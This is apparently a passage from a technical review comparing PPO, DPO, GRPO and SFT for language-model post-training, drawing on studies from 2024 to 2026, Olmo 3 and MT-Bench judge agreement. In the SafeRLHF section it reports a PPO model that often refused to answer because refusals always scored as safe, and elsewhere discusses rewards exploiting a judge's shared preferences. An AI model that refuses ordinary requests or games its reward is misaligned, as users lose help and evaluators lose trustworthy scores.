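SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They evaluated the results with two scoring models released with the dataset. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same project.

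In the main comparison, which used Llama 2 7B, PPO scored +1.69 for helpfulness, SFT −2.12 and DPO −2.86. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 52.1% to 95.8% but made the model slightly less helpful. With PPO, 99.5% of answers were safe, and the model also became more helpful.

That comparison hides a difference in training data. The DPO figures are those of a model that learned only from pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The safe answer wins every such pair, so the labels contain no information about which of two safe answers is more helpful. An appendix gives PPO's results with the same filters:

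| Pairs used for training | DPO: helpfulness, safe answers | PPO: helpfulness, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62, 71.8% | +1.69, 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46, 80.8% | +5.88, 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

PPO led on both measures with the first two sets of pairs. With the last set, which was the most heavily filtered, it was far less helpful than DPO because it often refused to answer, which always counts as safe. A researcher who had tested only that set would have recommended DPO. Changing the pairs affected each method's helpfulness more than switching methods did on any set except the last.

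The researchers tested programming by running the programs on test cases, so they needed no judge. After iterated DPO, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2%, 9.3% and 3.7% of the problems at the three levels of APPS, slightly fewer at each level than after SFT. On CodeContests, a harder set, SFT solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterated DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code.

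These are the largest gaps in the study, and judging errors cannot explain them. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness, because no test case shows whether an answer is right. PPO's advantage also depended on the model. With 7 billion parameters, the PPO model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

### Five datasets and a lead of 0.7 points

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another with PPO, using prompts from that dataset and a reward model trained on the same pairs. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. Scores are averages over six categories covering 11 benchmarks. The starting SFT model scored 56.8.

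| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (labels from a language model) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every row, by an average of 0.7 points. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the test is based on only five differences.

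The average combines gains and losses that depend heavily on single datasets. PPO's 2.3-point gain over DPO in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO reduced safety from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO reduced it to 79.4. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness on average, mainly because it scored 8 points lower on Nectar; on UltraFeedback it scored 2.2 points higher. Its average gain in reasoning was 1.3 points, again mostly because of Nectar. Coding was the only category in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, with an average gain of 2.9 points.

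In instruction following, the category closest to helpfulness, PPO scored 0.1 points higher than DPO. The category averages three tests. Two are versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the answers. PPO gained 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the first version. The third test, IFEval, uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length. For the average to rise by only 0.1, PPO must have scored about 3 points or more below DPO on IFEval, which means its answers followed checkable instructions less often even though GPT-4 preferred them.

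One reason to distrust the AlpacaEval gain in particular is that GPT-4, the judge in AlpacaEval, also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, the most successful dataset. A reward model trained on those labels learns GPT-4's preferences, and PPO then trains the policy to match them. Ivison and colleagues saw this when they varied β. The lowest value they tried gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but a worse score in mathematics. In a longer run, AlpacaEval 2 kept improving for three passes over the prompts, while IFEval peaked after half a pass and mathematics after one. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 does not correct for preferences that the judge and reward model share.

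Changing the preference data had a much larger effect than changing the method. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, including two versions of UltraFeedback, and average scores ranged from 51.5 with 2024 Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Part of that 9.5-point range comes from safety, where the Arena votes cut the score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the safety category, the range is about 5.5 points, from 49.4 to 54.8. Comparing either range with PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is not quite fair, because a range over 14 datasets is always wider than a typical difference between two of them. But the label alone could matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness. DPO reached 60.3 when the winner and loser in each pair were chosen by overall score and 61.0 when they were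 chosen by an average of the separate scores, a difference equal to PPO's average lead.

The quality of the answers in the training data had surprisingly little effect on DPO. Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of 10,000 pairs with answers from strong, middling and weak models, and DPO scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. Good labels and varied prompts seem to have mattered more than good answers, which fits DPO's reliance on the contrast between two answers.

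A better reward model could improve PPO further. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the PPO model's average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and its mathematics score from 53 to 58. The same recipe on the newer Llama 3 8B gave averages of 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO, and 65.8 with PPO and the larger reward model.

These gains took a lot of computing time. On UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took about three days on a pod of 256 chips, plus 10 hours for the reward model. Writing answers accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. The team cut one run from 60 hours to 12 by having the policy write 512 answers at a time instead of 64, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

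This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who recommend batches of 512 or more, but the two teams used the answers differently. Xu and colleagues made four updates from each batch of 512. Ivison and colleagues kept their updates at 64 answers each, so the policy had already changed several times before it learned from the last of the 512. The larger batch made the answers more out of date without making any single update less noisy. Their main PPO runs used batches of 64 and a frozen reference model, so advantage normalisation was the only one of Xu and colleagues' three settings they shared. PPO still beat DPO, which is further evidence that the other two settings matter less outside programming.

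### An answer missing from the data

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with an example of three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The only preference pair says that A is better than B. Because A and B start out equal, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities:

loss = log(1 + (π(B) / π(A))^β)

Here are two policies with the same ratio of 100 to 1:

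| | A | B | C | DPO loss with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.900 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| Policy 2 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.01 |

The two policies have the same DPO loss, although policy 2 nearly always gives an answer that no rater has seen. If B's probability reaches zero, the loss is zero however the remaining probability is divided between A and C.

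PPO uses a reward model, which can also be wrong about C. In Xu and colleagues' presentation of the example, the reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 10. PPO still avoids C because the KL penalty contains log(π(C) / π_ref(C)), which is infinite if the policy gives C any probability while the reference model gives it none. With β at 0.1, the best policy outputs A more than 99.9% of the time.

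The protection is weaker in practice, because a language model gives every answer some probability. If the reference model gives C one time in a million, the best policy with β = 1 gives C about 1% of the time. If the reference model gives C one time in a thousand, the figure is 92%. With β = 0.1, the best policy essentially always gives C, even if the reference model gives it only one time in a million. So the KL penalty rules out only answers that the reference model never gives. For any other answer, a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the penalty, as in the cases of reward over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm.

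The example also shows only that DPO's loss does not penalize policy 2, not that DPO will choose it. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, so C's share of the probability would shrink. The problem arises because answers share parameters, as in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample. In a small experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts, eight possible answers and simple neural networks, DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from giving them much probability.

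### Fresh answers and repeated rounds

One remedy is to run DPO on answers the policy itself gives. If policy 2 writes ten answers, about nine will be C. A rater can then mark A as better than C, a pair that a dataset collected beforehand would never contain, and the next round of DPO lowers C's probability.

In each round of iterated DPO, the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The resulting model becomes the reference for the next round. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe answers rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the full fixed dataset. In dialogue, iterated DPO's OpenAssistant score was about three fifths of the way from DPO's to PPO's.

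Repeating the process cannot correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model gave C a score of 10, each round would make C more common. On SafeRLHF, helpfulness stayed near −3 through all four rounds while safety improved, so fresh answers alone did not reproduce PPO's result. The labels are a less likely cause of the failure on APPS, because they came from running the programs. But when none of a model's five attempts at a problem worked, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's own solution as the chosen answer, so part of the data was not on-policy.

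A simpler remedy is to run SFT before DPO, so that the model's answers are closer to those in the DPO data. Without SFT on programming problems, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of the APPS problems, averaged over the three difficulty levels. With SFT first, it solved 12.8%. The share solved with PPO rose from 13.8% to 15.1%, so PPO depended much less on the starting model. Extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%.

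### Is it the fresh answers or the reward model?

PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, therefore kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two answers' log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset, while the online version learned from pairs of answers that the policy generated during training, labelled by a preference model trained on that same dataset.

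The policies were small, with 770 million parameters in most runs. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human raters, relabelling all the training pairs and later judging the finished policies on 2,048 prompts. Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets, both at its peak and at most given distances from the SFT model. Its lead was clearest on summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

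They then tested whether the online version did better because it saw a better range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. On most datasets, this policy did little better than with the original pairs, even though it had the same data as the online run. It came close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did, because the policy no longer saw each answer at about the time when it was likely to write it.

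This weakens the idea that DPO's only problem is a gap in the dataset. Pairs written by the finished online policy, which was far better than the SFT model, also improved the offline policy only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, presumably because the policy could already write such answers before training and so could learn from the contrast.

Tang and colleagues also measured how likely the policies were to produce the chosen answers in the original dataset. This probability fell in every run, and fell most in the offline runs. The offline policies became better at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one, with 60–70% accuracy, because both became less likely but the rejected one fell further. The online policies scored slightly under 50% on the same test but wrote better answers. A falling probability can therefore be harmless, since an online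 policy may be moving to answers better than either one in the pair, but an offline policy gets no feedback on the answers that become more likely instead.

Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results come from older models and a simulated judge, and the experiments tested neither PPO nor DPO.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar test with DPO itself and reached a different explanation. They asked why a reward model would help, since it learns from the same preference pairs as DPO and so cannot contain more information about what people prefer. Answers sampled from the policy add no human judgments either. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model and training directly on the preference pairs should produce equally good policies.

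In practice, GPT-4o preferred summaries from online DPO to those from offline DPO, by 10 to 12 points of win rate over a range of dataset sizes. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, with Pythia models. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Both versions used the same starting model, human labels, loss and settings, and took the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

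PPO's value model, clipping and explicit KL penalty cannot explain this gap, because neither version had them. Swamy and colleagues also count the gap as evidence against the view that DPO does worse because it fails to stay near the reference model, since both versions had the same restraint in their loss. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the same loss restrains different answers when the pairs change. In the three-answer example, it does not restrain C until C appears in a pair. Swamy and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this factor out, but they think it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

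Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the same number of preference pairs may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. Online training then uses the reward model to find a better policy. In support, they found that the reward models predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, as Huang and colleagues had found earlier. Reward models much smaller than the policy also did about as well in best-of-n sampling as larger ones.

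If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require hardly any writing, and online DPO gained only about 1 point. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with one particular reference summary. A judge then has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. Online DPO gained nothing in this test. Both results fit the explanation, although these tasks also differ from ordinary summarising in other ways. For the two-word summaries, GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results, and nobody in the study checked its preferences against people's.

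### Evidence from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) supports the value of fresh answers, but only in a narrow setting. It reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with shared code, tested mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. This version of GRPO had no KL penalty, so its lead over DPO cannot have come from the restraint that protects PPO in the three-answer example. However, its answers were checked against correct solutions during training, which is not possible when training a model for helpfulness.

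The methods' ranking changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, DPO solved 83.9% of problems and SFT solved 76.4%, barely more than the 75.8% the model solved before training. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, rose from last among the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Li has no GRPO results at 7 billion, so this change in ranking covers only SFT and the offline methods. On harder mathematics and on general reasoning, the methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within about half a point of one another. None of 19 alternatives to DPO's loss was significantly better than the original. Li reports no PPO results and did not measure helpfulness.

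*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and reward-based training reach the same policy only under certain conditions, and proposes a corrected loss. In tests starting from Llama 3 8B, every preference method beat the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2. The new loss won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO won 24.60%, a difference well within the random error for 805 prompts.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) tries to reconcile the two 2024 studies by proposing that DPO should do well when the preference data are varied and good, and PPO when the policy has to explore beyond them. Xu and colleagues' results with different starting models fit this, but Ivison and colleagues' results do not. Their best dataset, UltraFeedback, had varied prompts, yet PPO led DPO on it by 1.2 points, a lead at least as large as on any of the other four datasets. The same paper compares an 8% gain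 from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO, but the 8% is the best result for instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is for mathematics.

Developers have kept using DPO because it takes little compute and they can improve the data separately. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, describes DPO as the preference stage and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used it. Other researchers are trying to learn more from a fixed set of preference pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) first trains a separate preference model, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of win-or-lose labels. It treats iterated DPO as the strong baseline to match.

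## Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence

Developers can use both DPO and reinforcement learning, one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that it released in late 2025. Each of the main models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report scores after each stage, and the institute released each stage's training data and resulting model.

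### What enters each stage

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, which suits ordinary chat. The Instruct models learned from the following data:

| Stage | Prompts | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.15 million | Example answers, largely machine-written |
| DPO | 260,000 | Pairs of a better and a worse answer |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 | Its own answers, scored by programs or a model judge |

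The preference pairs did not require human raters. For some, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team assumed the larger model's answer was better. For others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models, and the team used the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one.

The next table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on IFEval after each stage. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions.

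| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SFT, DPO, RL | IFEval: SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 7 billion | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 | 81.7, 82.0, 85.6 |
| Instruct, 32 billion | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 | 87.7, 87.3, 88.8 |
| Think, 7 billion | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 | 77.9, 75.9, 88.2 |
| Think, 32 billion | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 | 83.9, 80.6, 89.0 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7 to 28 points but left IFEval scores about the same or lowered them. Reinforcement learning raised IFEval scores in all four models and lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores in three of them. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval typically differ by a little over 1 point, so chance cannot explain the 10-point drop in the larger Instruct model.

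The team later extended reinforcement learning for the larger Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score on IFBench, a test with less familiar instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as after SFT.

A model judge produced all the AlpacaEval scores and may have favored the style that DPO taught, so human raters might not have noticed the same decline. Reinforcement learning also brought large gains on other benchmarks. The larger Instruct model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 23.3 to 57.9 in the same stage that lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 10 points.

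Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the smaller Think model needed both DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT by also running each stage alone. The average score over ten tests, none of them a chat test, was 70.1 after SFT. It rose to 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. The two stages seem to contribute partly different improvements, though these are single runs.

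Other developers have used different sequences. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. *StatLLaMA* (2026) tried GRPO after SFT on a small statistics model, but found that GRPO was sensitive to its settings and often raised one test score while lowering another, so the paper used DPO instead.

### Learning from a contrast with weak answers

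One Olmo experiment repeats the comparison that Rafailov and colleagues made with Reddit summaries, where more SFT on the preferred summaries barely helped. Starting from an early 7-billion-parameter Think model that had already been through SFT, the researchers trained two versions on answers by Qwen3 32B. One used more SFT to imitate those answers, and the other used DPO, pairing each answer with one by Qwen3 0.6B.

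| | Average of ten tests | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, author of the chosen answers | 83.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, author of the rejected answers | 35.1 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered all ten of Olmo's scores, although Qwen3 32B was better than Olmo on every test. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these answers were worse than the examples Olmo had already learned from. DPO raised seven of the ten scores using the same answers as the preferred ones. IFEval was one of the three that fell. The ten tests again included no chat test, so this is mainly evidence about reasoning and programming.

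DPO's gradient suggests why the contrast helps. Suppose that a model checks its arithmetic in 60% of its answers, and that one adjustable number controls this habit. The authors of the chosen and rejected answers check theirs in 50% and 10%. SFT moves the model towards the chosen answers, so the average push on the habit is

0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1

and the model checks its work less often. DPO subtracts the push from the rejected answers. At the start of training, and apart from a constant factor, its push is

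(0.5 − 0.6) − (0.1 − 0.6) = +0.4

DPO makes checking more common because the chosen answers contain more of it than the rejected ones. The model's own rate of checking cancels out, so this happens even though checking is already more common in the model's answers than in either set.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the source of the idea for Olmo's pairs, tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model. The chosen answers came from models with only 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from even weaker models. DPO on these pairs matched the results of DPO on a preference dataset built with much stronger models. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the chosen answers, the larger model improved by 5.5 points on school mathematics problems, even though Llama was weaker than it on that test.

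DPO learns unwanted differences in the same way. Larger models tend to write longer answers, and in a fifth of the Qwen pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This limit lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the team preferred the shorter answers in informal tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model ended up better after reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

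When the team replaced the judge and the answering models in its older preference data with stronger ones, the average over nine tests barely changed (55.4 compared with 55.5). The answers had probably become too similar in quality to provide enough contrast. Adding weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4, and adding the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the stronger models had raised the score from 35.2 to 47.5 before these changes. The new pairs may have been better for chat, or GPT-4.1's labels may have favoured the same kinds of answers as AlpacaEval's judge, which is also an OpenAI model.

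### GRPO, step by step

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates how good an answer is by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers and Aᵢ is the advantage. In this invented example, a judge scores four answers between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6:

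| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advantage | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Advantage divided by the standard deviation (0.187) | +1.60 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.07 |

GRPO assigns each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, then applies a clipped update like PPO's. The update makes the tokens of answer 1 more likely and those of answers 3 and 4 less likely. If answer 1 contains a false sentence, that sentence also becomes more likely, because the reward applies to the whole answer.

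The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as in the last row, but Olmo 3 does not. Ettinger and colleagues dropped this step because it inflates the advantages for questions that are very easy or very hard. Dividing can also magnify noise in a judge's scores. If the four scores were 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, the advantages would be +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02, but division would turn them into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, almost as large as in the example.

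If all four answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all four answers right in 81% of groups. Olmo's training discards groups with equal rewards and samples others until the batch is full.

*WildTrace* (2026), which re-ran the Olmo 3 stages, used groups of eight and clipped the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.272. The upper limit is further from 1 than the lower limit, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely. Olmo 3 also has no KL penalty, and its developers report that removing it did not cause over-optimisation.

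Many open recipes have replaced PPO with GRPO, largely because GRPO needs fewer networks than PPO's four. The group average replaces the value model. Training without a KL penalty needs no reference model, and tasks where a program can check the answer need no reward model. GRPO requires more sampling, however. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the policy.

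These savings do not mean that GRPO gives better answers than PPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared the two on small models, averaging scores over eight categories such as writing and reasoning. With SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94 and GRPO scored 4.69. With Llama 3.2 3B, PPO scored 6.23 and GRPO scored slightly higher, at 6.36. Training with either method changed the average score by at most 0.15, so these differences may be due to chance.

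### Where the rewards come from

The Instruct models' reinforcement learning used four kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Share | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37% | A program compares the final answer with a known one |
| Checkable instructions | 22% | Programs test whether the answer meets every constraint |
| Programming | 12% | Test cases run on the code |
| General chat | 29% | Qwen3 32B gives a score from 0 to 1 |

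The judge model scores answers to some chat prompts using a reference answer, and scores answers to open-ended prompts without one. No program can check whether advice is useful or an explanation is clear, so the rewards closest to measuring helpfulness still depend on a model's scores.

Training on chat prompts scored by a judge seemed to protect the model's general manner. When the researchers trained only on checkable instructions, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell, while the full mixture kept both high. But the judge, Qwen3 32B, had also written many of the chosen answers for DPO. If it gives higher scores to text like its own, as other judges do, it may reward Olmo for sounding like Qwen.

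### Matched comparisons from 2026

Olmo 3's stages use different data, so their scores do not show which method is best. Several studies from 2026 trained the same starting model in different ways. The most closely matched, *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3 4B as a therapy chatbot to hold ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each conversation on a scale that clinical supervisors use for therapists, with a deduction for unsafe behaviour.

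GRPO and DPO used the same reward and about 18,000 judged conversations each. GRPO sampled four new conversations per patient throughout training. For DPO, the starting model produced four conversations per patient in advance, and the best and worst of the four formed a preference pair. SFT instead trained the model to imitate human therapists in real transcripts.

| Method | Score on nine skills (0 to 1) |
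|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.228 |
| SFT on human transcripts | 0.147 |
| DPO | 0.342 |
| A better prompt, with no training | 0.493 |
| GRPO | 0.593 |

The difference between GRPO and DPO is good evidence that training on newly generated answers helped here, as in the online experiments of Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues. SFT's result is harder to interpret because its examples came from elsewhere. The judge's scores for high-quality sessions by human therapists, from another collection, averaged only 0.41, so it may not reward what good therapists say in real conversations. Optimising the prompt also beat DPO, which suggests that the model could already do much of what the judge scored highly.

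Claude supplied the reward and also produced the scores in the table. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' scores, close to the 0.58 between clinicians. Ratings from two clinicians who did not know which model they were rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57 after GRPO. They did not rate the DPO or SFT models, so the ranking of the three methods depends on scores from Claude, which was also used to train two of them.

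A fairer test of SFT trains the model on its own successful answers. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) did this with counting problems that a program could check. GRPO and SFT used the same prompts and, in two of three comparisons, the same number of sampled answers. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher, although Chaudhry had tuned only SFT. Repeating SFT on fresh answers recovered about 30% of the gap in one comparison. Some of the remaining gap may exist because GRPO also learns from wrong answers, through their negative advantages, whereas SFT discards them. DPO similarly benefits from rejected answers.

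GRPO did less than SFT or DPO to make a model answer from supplied text instead of its own memory. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B passages that contradicted facts it had learned. Before further training, it followed the passage in 55.8% of the cases where it gave either the passage's answer or its own. Five versions of GRPO reached between 56.3% and 59.5%, SFT on conflicting passages reached 62.0%, and DPO reached 64.6%. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

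DPO trained on 4,500 pairs aimed at this behaviour, while four of the five GRPO versions rewarded something else, such as correct answers to ordinary questions, and improved at that. The fifth rewarded the passage's answer directly but reached only 56.6%, in a single run. This was probably because the model seldom wrote the passage's answer, which left GRPO little to reinforce, although the GRPO recipe added only 0.1 points even after SFT had made such answers more common. The comparison therefore applies only to these recipes, and the cause of GRPO's failure is still unknown.

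DPO does not always improve on SFT. In *AD4EDU* (2026), Psychias and Gao trained models to describe lecture slides for blind and low-vision students. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked most of the preference pairs after seeing each in both orders, and its choice changed with the order in 14.7% of cases. The researchers flagged these pairs but did not discard them for that reason.

DPO lowered similarity to the reference descriptions in all nine configurations. The 95% interval for SFT's win rate over DPO was 39% to 71% with one model judge and 47% to 78% with another, so either method could be better. A third judge, GPT-5.5 with a detailed rubric, gave DPO 6.32 out of 10 and SFT 5.37.

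The inconsistent labels may have caused this, but so may overtraining, since accuracy on held-out pairs peaked well before training ended. Human preferences did not provide a clear target either. Four blind or low-vision raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance on ordinary pairs, and they often preferred longer descriptions that the written standard penalised. The raters did not compare the SFT and DPO models, so it is not known which they would have found more useful.

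Whether DPO helps can depend on the preference data, even within one study. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO for several teams. On 100 prompts written by others, one team's DPO model won 9% of comparisons against its SFT model and lost 11%, and the rest were ties or cases where both failed. Another team's DPO model won 40% and lost 22%.

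The ranking also depends on which quality is being judged. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one LLaMA 7B model with PPO, DPO and two related methods. DPO was among the most factual on unfamiliar prompts, PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best combined short answers with useful alternatives when it refused a request. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with people on 81% of answers overall, with ties as a third verdict, but on only 63% when judging conciseness, so PPO's advantage in conciseness is less certain. None of these studies supports a general ranking, because the order changes with the task, the data and the reward.

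### What leading laboratories disclose

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported the number of labellers, the size of each dataset and the training settings for a commercial assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the training data or intermediate checkpoints of their leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot measure what each stage adds to those models' helpfulness, how much of the feedback comes from people, or how far the rewards depend on model judges.

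Companies that publish their models' weights usually disclose more about their methods than those that don't, and reports on several such models list DPO as a training stage. But most of these companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't run the comparisons on it that Olmo 3 makes possible.

Olmo 3 depends on some of these less open models. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B generated many of its SFT answers, GPT-4.1 generated others and judged preference pairs, and Qwen3 32B supplied chosen answers and rewards. Researchers can trace which answers Olmo 3 learned from, but not how the models that generated and judged those answers got their own preferences.

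## MT-Bench: agreement between judges and people from 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence on PPO and DPO comes from AI judges. Researchers usually justify trusting these judges by citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure excludes ties and averages over pairs of models that were often far apart in ability. When researchers compare two training methods on the same starting model, ties count and the resulting models are usually closer in ability.

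### The 2023 experiment

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, and three open models with 13 billion parameters, one of which had received no fine-tuning.

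The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. They earned about $35 an hour and were asked to use the tie button sparingly. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

The table shows agreement on the first question of each pair. Results for the follow-up questions were similar.

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
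| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |

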